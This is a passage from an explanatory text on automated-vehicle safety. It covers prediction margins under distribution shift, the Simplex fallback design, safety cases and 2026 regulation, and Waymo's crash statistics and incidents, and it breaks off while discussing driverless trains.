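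The guarantee holds on average over all pedestrians. If one in nine is a child, the circles could contain 95% of the adults and only 50% of the children and still reach 90% overall.

It also fails under distribution shift. If a school opens beside the route, more pedestrians will run and change direction. The new scores will tend to rank near the top, and more than 10% will exceed 0.8 metres.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) measured how far the guarantee fails on seven sets of engineering data, with a target of 95%. In the mild shift, most new cases came from one end of the range in the training data. In the severe shift, they fell outside that range (for example, concrete older than any in the training data) or came from a new situation (for example, an engine with a new type of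 fault).

| Method | Truth within margin, no shift | Mild shift | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin, as in the shuttle example | 96% | 89% | 48% |
| Margin that grows with the model's own uncertainty | 96% | 94% | 75% |
| Margin based mainly on similar cases | 96% | 95% | 88%, but no answer in 85% of cases |

Even under the mild shift, the fixed margin contained the truth only 79% of the time in the worst-affected group of cases, which is lower than its average. The 75% in the second row also combines very different results. On some data the margins were uselessly wide and contained nearly everything, while on one set, about yachts, they contained the truth only 32% of the time.

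One test used an air-quality sensor whose model was trained on data recorded before December 2004. On held-out data from the same period, the error margins contained the true value 93% to 97% of the time. From December to March, the figure for one method fell to between 69% and 74%. The earlier data did not reveal this problem because the shift came with the winter. *KMM-CP* (2026) reports similar failures in predicting the properties of molecules. On one dataset, the average gap between stated and actual coverage rose from 0.4 to 18 percentage points.

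The method in the last row gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new one, and gives no answer if there are too few of them. Giving no answer is the most honest response to severe shift, but on the concrete data only 67% of the few answers the method gave were right. A moving vehicle also needs a fallback for when it gets no answer.

### The Simplex design

In 2001 Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described how to use a complex controller that nobody can fully verify. His Simplex design adds a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a check that switches to it before the system leaves the recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe.

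Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 8 m/s towards a parked van, and its simple controller can only brake, at 2 m/s². It needs v²/4 = 16 metres to stop, so the state is recoverable if the gap is at least 16 metres. Ten times a second, the following happens:

1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. The check calculates the shuttle's speed and gap a tenth of a second later.
3. If the simple controller could still stop in time from there, the complex controller keeps control.
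4. Otherwise the simple controller takes over immediately.

If the gap is 17 metres and the complex controller proposes to hold its speed, the next gap will be 16.2 metres and the check allows it. A tenth of a second later the complex controller proposes the same again, but this would reduce the gap to 15.4 metres, which is too short to stop in. The simple controller takes over and stops the shuttle 0.2 metres from the van. If the check tested only the current gap, it would switch at 15.4 metres, too late to avoid hitting the van.

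The complex controller can then be a neural network, because the shuttle stops in time whatever the network outputs. Sha pointed to the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used rules proven on the older 747.

The guarantee depends on the braking figure and the measured gap. On ice the shuttle might brake at only 1 m/s² and need 32 metres, so the design works only if something else keeps the shuttle off ice. If both controllers rely on the same learned software to find obstacles, they will both miss any van that it misses, which is a common-cause failure. A separate radar for the simple controller would help. In Tempe, Volvo's emergency braking could have served as this kind of separate backup if it had been on.

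### Where to stop and whom to ask

The shuttle also needs somewhere to stop. J3016 uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it can't continue its trip. "Minimal" means the least risk available, which may still be considerable. The vehicle might stop in its lane, pull over, or drive slowly to the next lay-by. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* cites research from 2024 in which the timing and place of the stop affected safety after a fault.

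Whether a shuttle with a broken sensor should stop in its lane or drive on can depend on how quickly a recovery crew can clear it. Suppose standing in the lane carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision each minute, and driving slowly to a lay-by takes a minute and carries a 1 in 20,000 chance. If a crew needs 20 minutes to arrive, the risk of standing is about 1 in 5,000, so the shuttle should drive on. If somebody can clear it within two minutes, the risk of standing is 1 in 50,000, so it should stop at once. These estimates of the risk of standing don't include the harm to a patient whose ambulance is stuck behind the shuttle.

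Remote assistance can shorten the wait. A remote person looks at the camera pictures and answers a question, such as whether the shuttle may cross a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry. The shuttle still steers, brakes and avoids obstacles itself, so a slow connection delays the shuttle but doesn't make it hit anything. In remote driving, the person steers, and with a delay of 0.3 seconds, a shuttle moving at 8 m/s travels 2.4 metres before it responds. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) adds that remote driving works only where the network is good, which can break an ODD into separate "islands". It suggests combining remote drivers with onboard automation, so that each covers places the other can't.

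Remote assistance can't replace a minimal risk condition, because vehicles need somewhere safe to wait when many request help at once. Vehicles rarely need help at the same time, so a small staff is usually enough. If each of 1,000 vehicles requests help once every two hours and an answer takes a minute, about eight people are busy on average, and a staff of 20 seems generous. But if a power cut knocks out the traffic lights and all 1,000 vehicles request help at once, the last one waits 50 minutes.

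### Changing the surroundings again

Designers can also return to enveloping. A dedicated lane keeps other traffic away. A traffic signal with a radio transmitter tells vehicles its colour, so a camera doesn't have to find it behind a lorry or against the sun. A detailed map stores the positions of kerbs, lanes and signals, so the software knows in advance where to look for them. The cost falls on different people in each case:

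| Change | Who pays | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated lane | The road authority, and drivers who lose the lane | People in equipped vehicles |
| Signals that transmit their colour | The city for transmitters, vehicle owners for receivers | Anyone with a receiver, once both exist |
| Detailed map | The operator of the vehicles | Usually that operator alone |

Dedicated lanes and transmitters need public money before many vehicles can use them, a problem the automated highway of the 1990s also had. An operator can pay for a map of one city and start work there, which probably helps explain why driverless taxis began with maps. But competitors each have to map the same streets, and none of them controls what happens there. If each kilometre of street changes once every 50 days on average, a city with 1,000 km of streets has 20 changes a day, and the map is wrong until someone records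 them. A vehicle therefore still has to detect when the street differs from the map.

The US government has decided against paying for special roads for automated vehicles. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) explains that, in its September 2026 strategy, the government assumes these vehicles will work with existing infrastructure and expects no special investment from road owners in the foreseeable future. It supports cheaper changes, such as machine-readable traffic rules and live data on road closures.

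Car parks are easier to alter because one owner controls the whole site and can charge for the result. ERTICO's *New EU rules for Automated Valet Parking* describes rules for cars that park themselves with nobody inside, including how the cars work with equipment in the garage.

### Safety cases

A company still has to convince others that these protections are enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what the safety case for a vehicle without a human driver should contain. It lists hazards and common mistakes that the company has to address or justify not addressing, and requires an independent assessment, but doesn't prescribe a number of test miles or a pass mark.

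*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* works through part of a case for automated trucks that drive between freight depots. The main claim is that a truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. It rests on three smaller claims:

- The truck measures the conditions around it correctly.
- It recognises from these measurements that it has left its ODD.
- It then carries out the manoeuvre that brings it to a minimal risk condition.

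The company has to support each claim with evidence, such as test results. This makes weak points easier to find. If each of the three steps works 99% of the time, independently of the others, all three work 97% of the time. A truck that leaves its operational design domain (ODD) once a week would then fail to respond properly about once every eight months.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the road-vehicle standards to learned components. It covers how to choose and check training data, test a component, monitor it in use, and argue that it is safe enough. It is a preliminary specification, which ISO can revise or turn into a full standard.

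The main objection to safety cases is that a company writes its own and has an incentive to look for evidence that its system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft, largely because the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. UL 4600's lists of hazards and its independent assessors may reduce this bias, but an assessor who sees only the company's evidence can't correct it completely.

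### Driving rules in late 2026

Regulators can require a safety case, driving tests, or both. The United Nations rules approved in June 2026 rely mainly on the safety case. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, support their claims with simulations, test-track trials and road trials, and report on performance after approval.

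The rules come in two versions. One is a regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives these countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do, so it was not yet in force in December. The other is a global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States and China can adapt into their own law. In its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules as a beginning but said they did not definitively validate the technology.

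American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal rule yet requires a test of how well an automated system drives. Many existing rules are written for vehicles with a driver and controls for one. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that in July 2026 the road safety agency NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption to deploy its robotaxis commercially. It was the first such exemption for taxis without standard features such as a steering wheel or pedals.

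Tesla certified its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, without asking for an exemption, and NHTSA opened an investigation in September. The agency has proposed changes to six standards to accommodate such vehicles, but they were not final on 3 December, according to IT之家's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026).

NHTSA also plans objective, repeatable tests of driving competence. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle passes, and officials hope to finish before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). For trucks, a House bill would instead require a safety case from manufacturers, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026).

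European Union rules from 2022 allow up to 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type to be registered a year, according to Europalov, a Norwegian database of European law. In March 2026 the EU lifted this limit for automated valet parking, the use with the most controlled surroundings.

In Great Britain, a permit scheme for driverless passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation*. The government is still settling the principles for authorising self-driving vehicles. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* describes ten draft principles, which aim to ensure that these vehicles match or exceed careful and competent human drivers, and reports that the consultation closed in September.

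China combines required tests with a safety case. Its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles takes effect on 1 July 2027 and requires simulation, field and road tests, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Officials will also assess a safety case, according to IGARR's *China* (2026), which describes the draft. TechNode reports that the final text also covers remote assistance.

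Combining a fixed test with a safety case makes sense because each covers a weakness of the other. A fixed test treats every company alike, but companies will design for the situations it lists, much as loan applicants adapt to a bank's threshold. A safety case can address situations outside the list, but it depends on the company's candour and the assessor's judgement.

Neither method can show before approval that a vehicle kills no more people than competent human drivers do, because doing so would take far too many test miles, as Kalra and Paddock calculated. The UN rules therefore require manufacturers to keep monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are on the road.

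## Driverless taxis, 2018 to 2026: the record on city streets

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, started selling taxi rides in the suburbs of Phoenix in December 2018, at first with an employee behind the wheel. It opened a service without drivers to the public there in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco and Los Angeles. By November 2026 it operated in 15 American cities, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, and had about 4,500 cars. Bloomberg's estimates from September, which Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reproduces, show where most of them were:

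| Metropolitan area | Cars (at least) | Service area in km² (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 1,200 | 860 |
| Los Angeles | 900 | 310 |
| Phoenix | 500 | 900 |
| Austin | 300 | 390 |
| Atlanta | 200 | 260 |
| Miami | 200 | 260 |

Passengers took 1.53 million rides in California alone in September, a state record (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo reportedly wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

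Zoox and Tesla run smaller American services, and Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis in Chinese cities. American operators have to report their crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.

### Crash rates

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

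| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone died or had a serious injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Someone had any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% rarer, and injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% rarer. The improvement was smallest for rear-end crashes, at 48%. These made up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

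Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires and counts them regardless of fault. For human drivers, it uses police records from the same counties, leaves out freeways (motorways), and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Because people don't report every crash, it assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from the records. Without that correction, the human injury rate would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

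The 95% figure is based on about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can affect a count this small, and three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

One objection is that many of the cars are empty, so nobody inside can be hurt. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes. This is a good answer, but a city that wants to know the risk of transporting people should also count the empty miles. At California's share, each mile with a passenger requires 1.92 miles of driving, which raises the injury rate from 0.67 to about 1.29 per million passenger-carrying miles, still about a third of the rate for human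 drivers.

The human average also includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and old cars. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for them. Insurance data do allow a comparison with newer cars. The insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, studied 25 million miles driven by Waymo's cars and found 92% fewer injury claims than for all human drivers and 90% fewer than for drivers of cars built between 2018 and 2021.

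Waymo has an obvious interest in these results. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Waymo, describe the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. The company also publishes the underlying data so that others can check its calculations.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, compared driverless cars with human drivers using the federal reports for 2021 to 2024. It removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes, then kept the 22% of the remaining 736 that it judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). For crashes with injuries, the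 rate was 81% lower.

IIHS found that Waymo's overall crash rate, compared with that of human drivers, was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the data covered few miles. Waymo reported that its injury crash rate in San Francisco was 90% lower. The two San Francisco figures aren't directly comparable because IIHS included crashes that only damaged property. A single percentage for safety omits these differences between cities and types of crash. IIHS concluded that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and that the federal data weren't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

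Nobody has yet shown that driverless taxis cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo's mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a test would need, but they assumed that nobody would die during the test. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of vehicles at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo publishes no separate result for deaths because it considers its mileage too small.

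There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on the streets they serve. The difference is large enough to remain even if the comparison contains sizable errors, and an outside institute found a similar reduction in injuries using a different method. The evidence doesn't cover freeways or cities with much snow. It also counts only crashes, so it omits incidents such as a car blocking an ambulance or speeding past road workers.

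### When stopping or pulling over is dangerous

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her and stopped with her underneath. According to Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise's lawyers, the software misclassified the crash as a side impact, after which the car was designed to clear the lane. It pulled forward about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, dragging her with it. One of its cameras had her legs in view throughout, but the software didn't track them.

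Pulling over after a minor crash is usually sensible because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. San Francisco's fire department had also complained for months about driverless cars blocking its crews. But the software let the car move because it hadn't recognised anyone underneath, without confirming that no one was there. Railway engineers had learned from the accident at Abbots Ripton not to treat a missing warning as proof that the line was clear.

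Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after a crash like this one. California suspended Cruise's permit and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging from officials, which Cruise denied. In 2024 Cruise admitted that it had sent federal investigators a false report, a serious failure because regulators who rely on a company's safety case need the company to be candid. General Motors stopped funding the taxis that year.

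On 17 November 2026 a Waymo stopped on trolley tracks in San Diego. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* reports that the warning lights flashed, the gates came down, and the car reversed through the gate arm, breaking it, to get off the tracks. There was no report of a train hitting the car. Its mistake was stopping on the tracks, since railways advise human drivers in that position to break through the gate too.

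A driverless car that cannot continue must still interpret its surroundings to stop safely, because the safest place to stop depends on what is under the car, behind it and crossing its path. A train, by contrast, can stop almost anywhere on its line because signals hold back the trains behind it.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights there. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car sent a request for a remote assistant to confirm its decision, a check Waymo had introduced as a precaution when its fleet was small. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* acknowledges that these requests spiked and formed a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed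 streets.

Here is how such a backlog grows, with invented numbers. Suppose the cars send 80 requests a minute and each takes 30 seconds to answer. Forty people can just keep up. Twenty people can answer only 40 a minute, so the backlog grows by 40 every minute:

| Minutes since the lights went out | Cars waiting | Wait for the next car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 minute |
| 5 | 200 | 5 minutes |
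| 10 | 400 | 10 minutes |

A waiting car sends no new requests, so the backlog eventually stops growing, but by then much of the fleet is stopped in the road.

Remote staff have little work on ordinary days. By Hubbard's figures, they helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.2 times a minute. If each request took 30 seconds, this would keep less than one person busy on average. The 80 requests a minute in the example are 65 times that rate.

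The fleet needed help all at once because one power failure affected every car in the area and every car ran the same program. If 1,000 human drivers each have an independent 1% chance of hesitating at a certain kind of junction, about ten of them will hesitate. If 1,000 cars share a program that has a 1% chance of being unable to handle the junction, usually none will hesitate, but one time in 100 all of them will. The average is ten in both cases, but a city can cope with ten stopped cars much more easily than with 1,000. Waymo's case was less extreme because its cars asked for help only occasionally, but the power failure made all of them more likely to ask at the same time.

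In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates that a poor system for sorting requests may have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have. He noticed in pictures from that day that some taxis were blocking others. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, they may spend their time on cars that can't move while the car at the front of the jam waits. Smith also argues that a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane until a person helps, as no human driver would, could be classed as Level 3, the level that depends on a person to take over. He wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to exclude such stops.

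Waymo paused the service during the outage and sent its cars back to their depots in waves. It later began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. In the example above, halving the number of requests helps as much as doubling the staff. But the change also removes a check that Waymo once thought necessary, so it is safe only if the cars' own decisions at dark signals were nearly always right.

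### Floods

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo described the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), saying that a car "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane on a faster road. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

Koopman and Widen expected cars to have more trouble detecting that conditions had become unsuitable than stopping afterwards. In this case, the car detected the water but failed to stop, so a runtime monitor that only reported the water would not have helped.

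On the same day, Waymo narrowed the cars' operational design domain by changing its maps and weather rules to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. It could change the whole fleet at once because it owns every car and they all run the same software, though a fault in that software also spreads to every car. The change was an interim measure, and Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

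On 18 November, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that one of the remaining cars stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street, blocking one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use. Another was disabled elsewhere in the city. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

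Stopping before the water was better than driving into it, but it spared the owner's car by holding up everyone behind it. Five days later, Waymo avoided both problems by pausing the service before the next storms arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). People who had planned to take a Waymo during Thanksgiving week had to find another way to travel.

### Closed freeway lanes

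Freeways have no crossing traffic and hardly any pedestrians, so they ought to be easier for an automated car than city streets. In 2026 they were the part of the network that Waymo had to give up. Its cars repeatedly drove into lanes that road crews had closed:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In Phoenix, six cars in all pass ramp-closure signs and enter construction zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving. |
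| 18 May | In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drive between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricts freeway driving again. |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall of 3,871 vehicles. |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software and begins to resume freeway trips. |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes. |
| 9 November | Three more. |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's cars from its freeways. |
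| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. |

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave two causes for the spring incidents. Some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, and others drove between the cones because they gave too much weight to avoiding a different hazard. The new software recognised construction zones better, ranked them above other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned roadworks and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a zone.

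The Phoenix closures had been planned in advance, so a list of them existed. Both the general problem of road closures and these specific closures were foreseeable, but the cars still drove in. Seven cars made the same mistake on one day, as one would expect from a shared program, though this may be partly because they were all using the same road.

The eleven incidents in the autumn show that the June software didn't solve the problem. It is harder to tell whether the software reduced the problem without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove before and after the update. California's Department of Motor Vehicles acted without waiting for that comparison. After three cars entered a closure on Route 101 and another tried to get past a police roadblock, it declared Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", as KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports. Waymo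 pointed out that none of the closed-lane incidents had caused a collision or an injury, and paused freeway trips in every state. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that this pause is also the interim remedy in the new recall.

A freeway stops being a controlled environment when a crew closes a lane. People then work on foot beside fast traffic, with plastic cones in place of a concrete barrier. A car that relies on freeways usually having no pedestrians is most dangerous in these work zones, and at freeway speed it also needs much more room to stop.

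### School buses and police officers

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for such a bus and then drove on before the arm had folded back, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. The fault affected software that Waymo released from 20 August, and a release on 5 November was meant to fix it.

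A year later NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the violations under review had happened after Waymo reported that the remedy was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A stopped school bus is a common, foreseeable hazard. It has a standard colour, standard lights and a fold-out sign, and the law gives one correct response. Anticipating a situation therefore doesn't guarantee that a learned system will handle it, or that a repair tested by its maker will work on the road.

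NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a Waymo that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Waymo says the child ran out from behind a parked vehicle and the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. The company calculated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That estimate may well be right, but it comes from Waymo's own model.

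The second recall of 19 November concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo had followed an officer's directions but failed to stay stopped when something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. Uber's car in Tempe had similarly discarded data on Elaine Herzberg's earlier movements. A person remembers an officer who is briefly out of sight, but designers have to build that memory into a car's software. Waymo had finished updating its software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

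### People who obstruct or damage the cars

People started attacking Waymo's cars almost as soon as they appeared. By the end of 2018, police in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, had recorded about 20 cases in two years of people slashing tyres, throwing rocks or trying to force the cars off the road. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco found that a traffic cone on the bonnet immobilised a driverless taxi until somebody removed the cone. A crowd there burned a Waymo in February 2024, and people burned several more during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025. Waymo suspended service in the affected area, and ridership in California stayed low until September, according to an earlier analysis that Hubbard cites.

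In 2025 a San Francisco prankster, Riley Walz, announced that about 50 people had ordered Waymos to the same dead-end street at once. Each request was valid on its own. The harm came from the number of cars in one place, so nobody had to fool a sensor or break into a computer.

These people used cones and matches rather than the more expensive stickers and printed patterns that researchers design to fool image recognition. The cone works because the car stops, as its designers intended, when it can't tell whether it is safe to go on. The designers could make the car less likely to stop, but then it might drive on with a real obstruction in front of it. A human taxi driver would get out and remove the cone, and might deter people from putting it there.

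### Gigerenzer's prediction

In *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022), the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer proposed a "stable-world principle". He argued that complex algorithms work best in stable, well-defined situations with plenty of data, while human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty. He therefore predicted that automated cars would stay in restricted areas rather than drive themselves anywhere, and that cities would rebuild themselves and restrict human behaviour to make the streets predictable enough for the cars.

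Waymo's cars stay in restricted areas. They serve mapped districts, remain in their depots when storms approach, and no longer use freeways. But San Francisco's service area alone covers at least 860 km², and *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo added that area in five regions within a week in late October 2026. If an area of any size counts as restricted, the prediction can fail only when a car can drive everywhere. It would be more informative to ask how quickly the restrictions are loosening. In 2026, they loosened quickly on city streets but not at all on freeways.

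The record supports Gigerenzer's principle only in part. Waymo's cars have improved most on human drivers at city intersections, where it is hard to predict what other people will do. The principle fits the blackout, the floods and the moving cones better, because in those cases the surroundings changed and the cars' usual response no longer suited them. A street can be unpredictable from second to second and still be stable in Gigerenzer's sense, because the same kinds of surprise recur every day and the cars have driven enough miles to learn them.

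Cities have not rebuilt their streets for driverless taxis. Waymo's cars use the same lanes and signals as everyone else, and pedestrians still cross where they like. People have done most of the adapting so far. By the end of 2025, Waymo had trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other first responders to deal with its cars. Smith thinks that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the companies by spending publicly paid time on the cars.

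## Trains and robots outside their enclosures, 2018 to 2026

Driverless taxis began on open streets, and Waymo restricted them where they had trouble. By contrast, automatic trains and factory robots have worked behind fences for decades, and engineers are now testing how much of the fencing they can remove.

### Why most main lines still have drivers

Metros were the first railways to run without drivers because they are closed systems. *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (2026) notes that they have no roads crossing the track and no forest beside it. Regional lines have frequent unprotected level crossings, ageing equipment, no trackside barriers, and mixed freight and passenger traffic, according to *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation* (Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues, 2026). *LiDAR-Guided Monocular 3D Object Detection for Long-Range Railway Monitoring*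 (2025) reports that track intrusions account for 61% of railway accidents and level crossings for another 24%.

Block working keeps trains apart, but it doesn't detect a cow or a fallen tree on the track. Neither does ETCS, the European system that stops trains from speeding or passing stop signals. Its designers didn't plan for obstacle detection, so Gurnik's team had to add a layer of software between ETCS and the automatic driver.

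Old equipment makes this harder. The team's test vehicle is a rebuilt diesel railbus from 1976. Braakman, Lammers and colleagues (2026) explain in *Results of automatically stabling a train* that engineers in a Dutch trial had to write adapters for the national signalling system. They also had to build their own traffic-management software, because the Netherlands had none that could send instructions to an automatic train.

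A driver also notices when the train has hit something. A driverless train needs sensors for this too, or it may keep going with a person or a branch underneath, much as Cruise's taxi did in San Francisco. *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* found no datasets of train collisions that software could learn from.

### Ore trains in Western Australia

The mining company Rio Tinto made its first delivery of iron ore by driverless train in July 2018. Its network in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia, has about 200 locomotives and more than 1,700 km of track, according to HeavyQuip Magazine's *The world's largest robot achieves its first delivery for Rio Tinto* (2018). An average round trip covers 800 km and takes about 40 hours, including loading and unloading. Staff in Perth, 1,500 km away, set the routes and can watch through cameras on the locomotives.

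The trains are 2.4 km long and cross 42 public roads at level crossings, according to Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*. There is about one crossing for every 40 km of track. Rio Tinto installed cameras and upgraded the protection at all of them. By the company's own assessment, automation has reduced the risk at crossings.

Kangaroos and floods can reach the track in the Pilbara, but automated trains are much easier to run there than on a European main line. One company runs the mines, the trains and the ports, few people live near the track, and a stopped train holds up ore rather than passengers. The programme cost $940 million, or roughly $550,000 per kilometre of track. A mine can earn that back, but a rural passenger line with a few trains a day probably can't.

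### How far ahead a train has to see

The Dutch trial shows why obstacle detection is harder for trains than for cars. Braakman and colleagues assumed that their train would take one second to react and then brake at 1.1 m/s². At a speed of v metres per second, it therefore needs

v + v²/2.2 metres to stop.

The stopping distance is 50 metres from 34 km/h and 247 metres from 80 km/h, and it would be about 580 metres from the line's limit of 125 km/h. Heavier or faster trains can need 1,000 metres to stop.

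The same formula gives the highest speed at which this train could stop for something it detects at a given distance:

| Who or what detects the obstacle | Distance | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch train's stereo camera, person in a reflective vest | 50 m | 34 km/h |
| Human driver, person at night | Under 60 m | Under 38 km/h |
| Dutch train's camera and lidar, person in a reflective vest | 70 m | 41 km/h |
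| Human driver, person by day | 240 m | 79 km/h |
| Typical limits of lidar (laser ranging) | 250 to 500 m | 81 to 115 km/h |

The figures for drivers come from German field experiments, which show that human drivers can't stop for most obstacles either. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) collects these experiments with others from Japan and Russia. It also cites an analysis of two years of accidents in one European region, in which drivers could avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility and only 12% overall. The 28% figure is uncertain, with a range from 16% to 40%. Main-line trains depend on a clear track because the driver usually can't prevent a crash once something is on it.

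Engineers can extend the detection range by adding sensors off the train. According to CORDIS's *Improving autonomous object detection systems for trains*, the European research project SMART2 aimed to detect objects up to 1,000 metres from the train, and beyond 2 km with help from trackside and airborne sensors. Trackside sensors can also detect objects around a bend, where sensors on the train can't see them.

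### What the trials found

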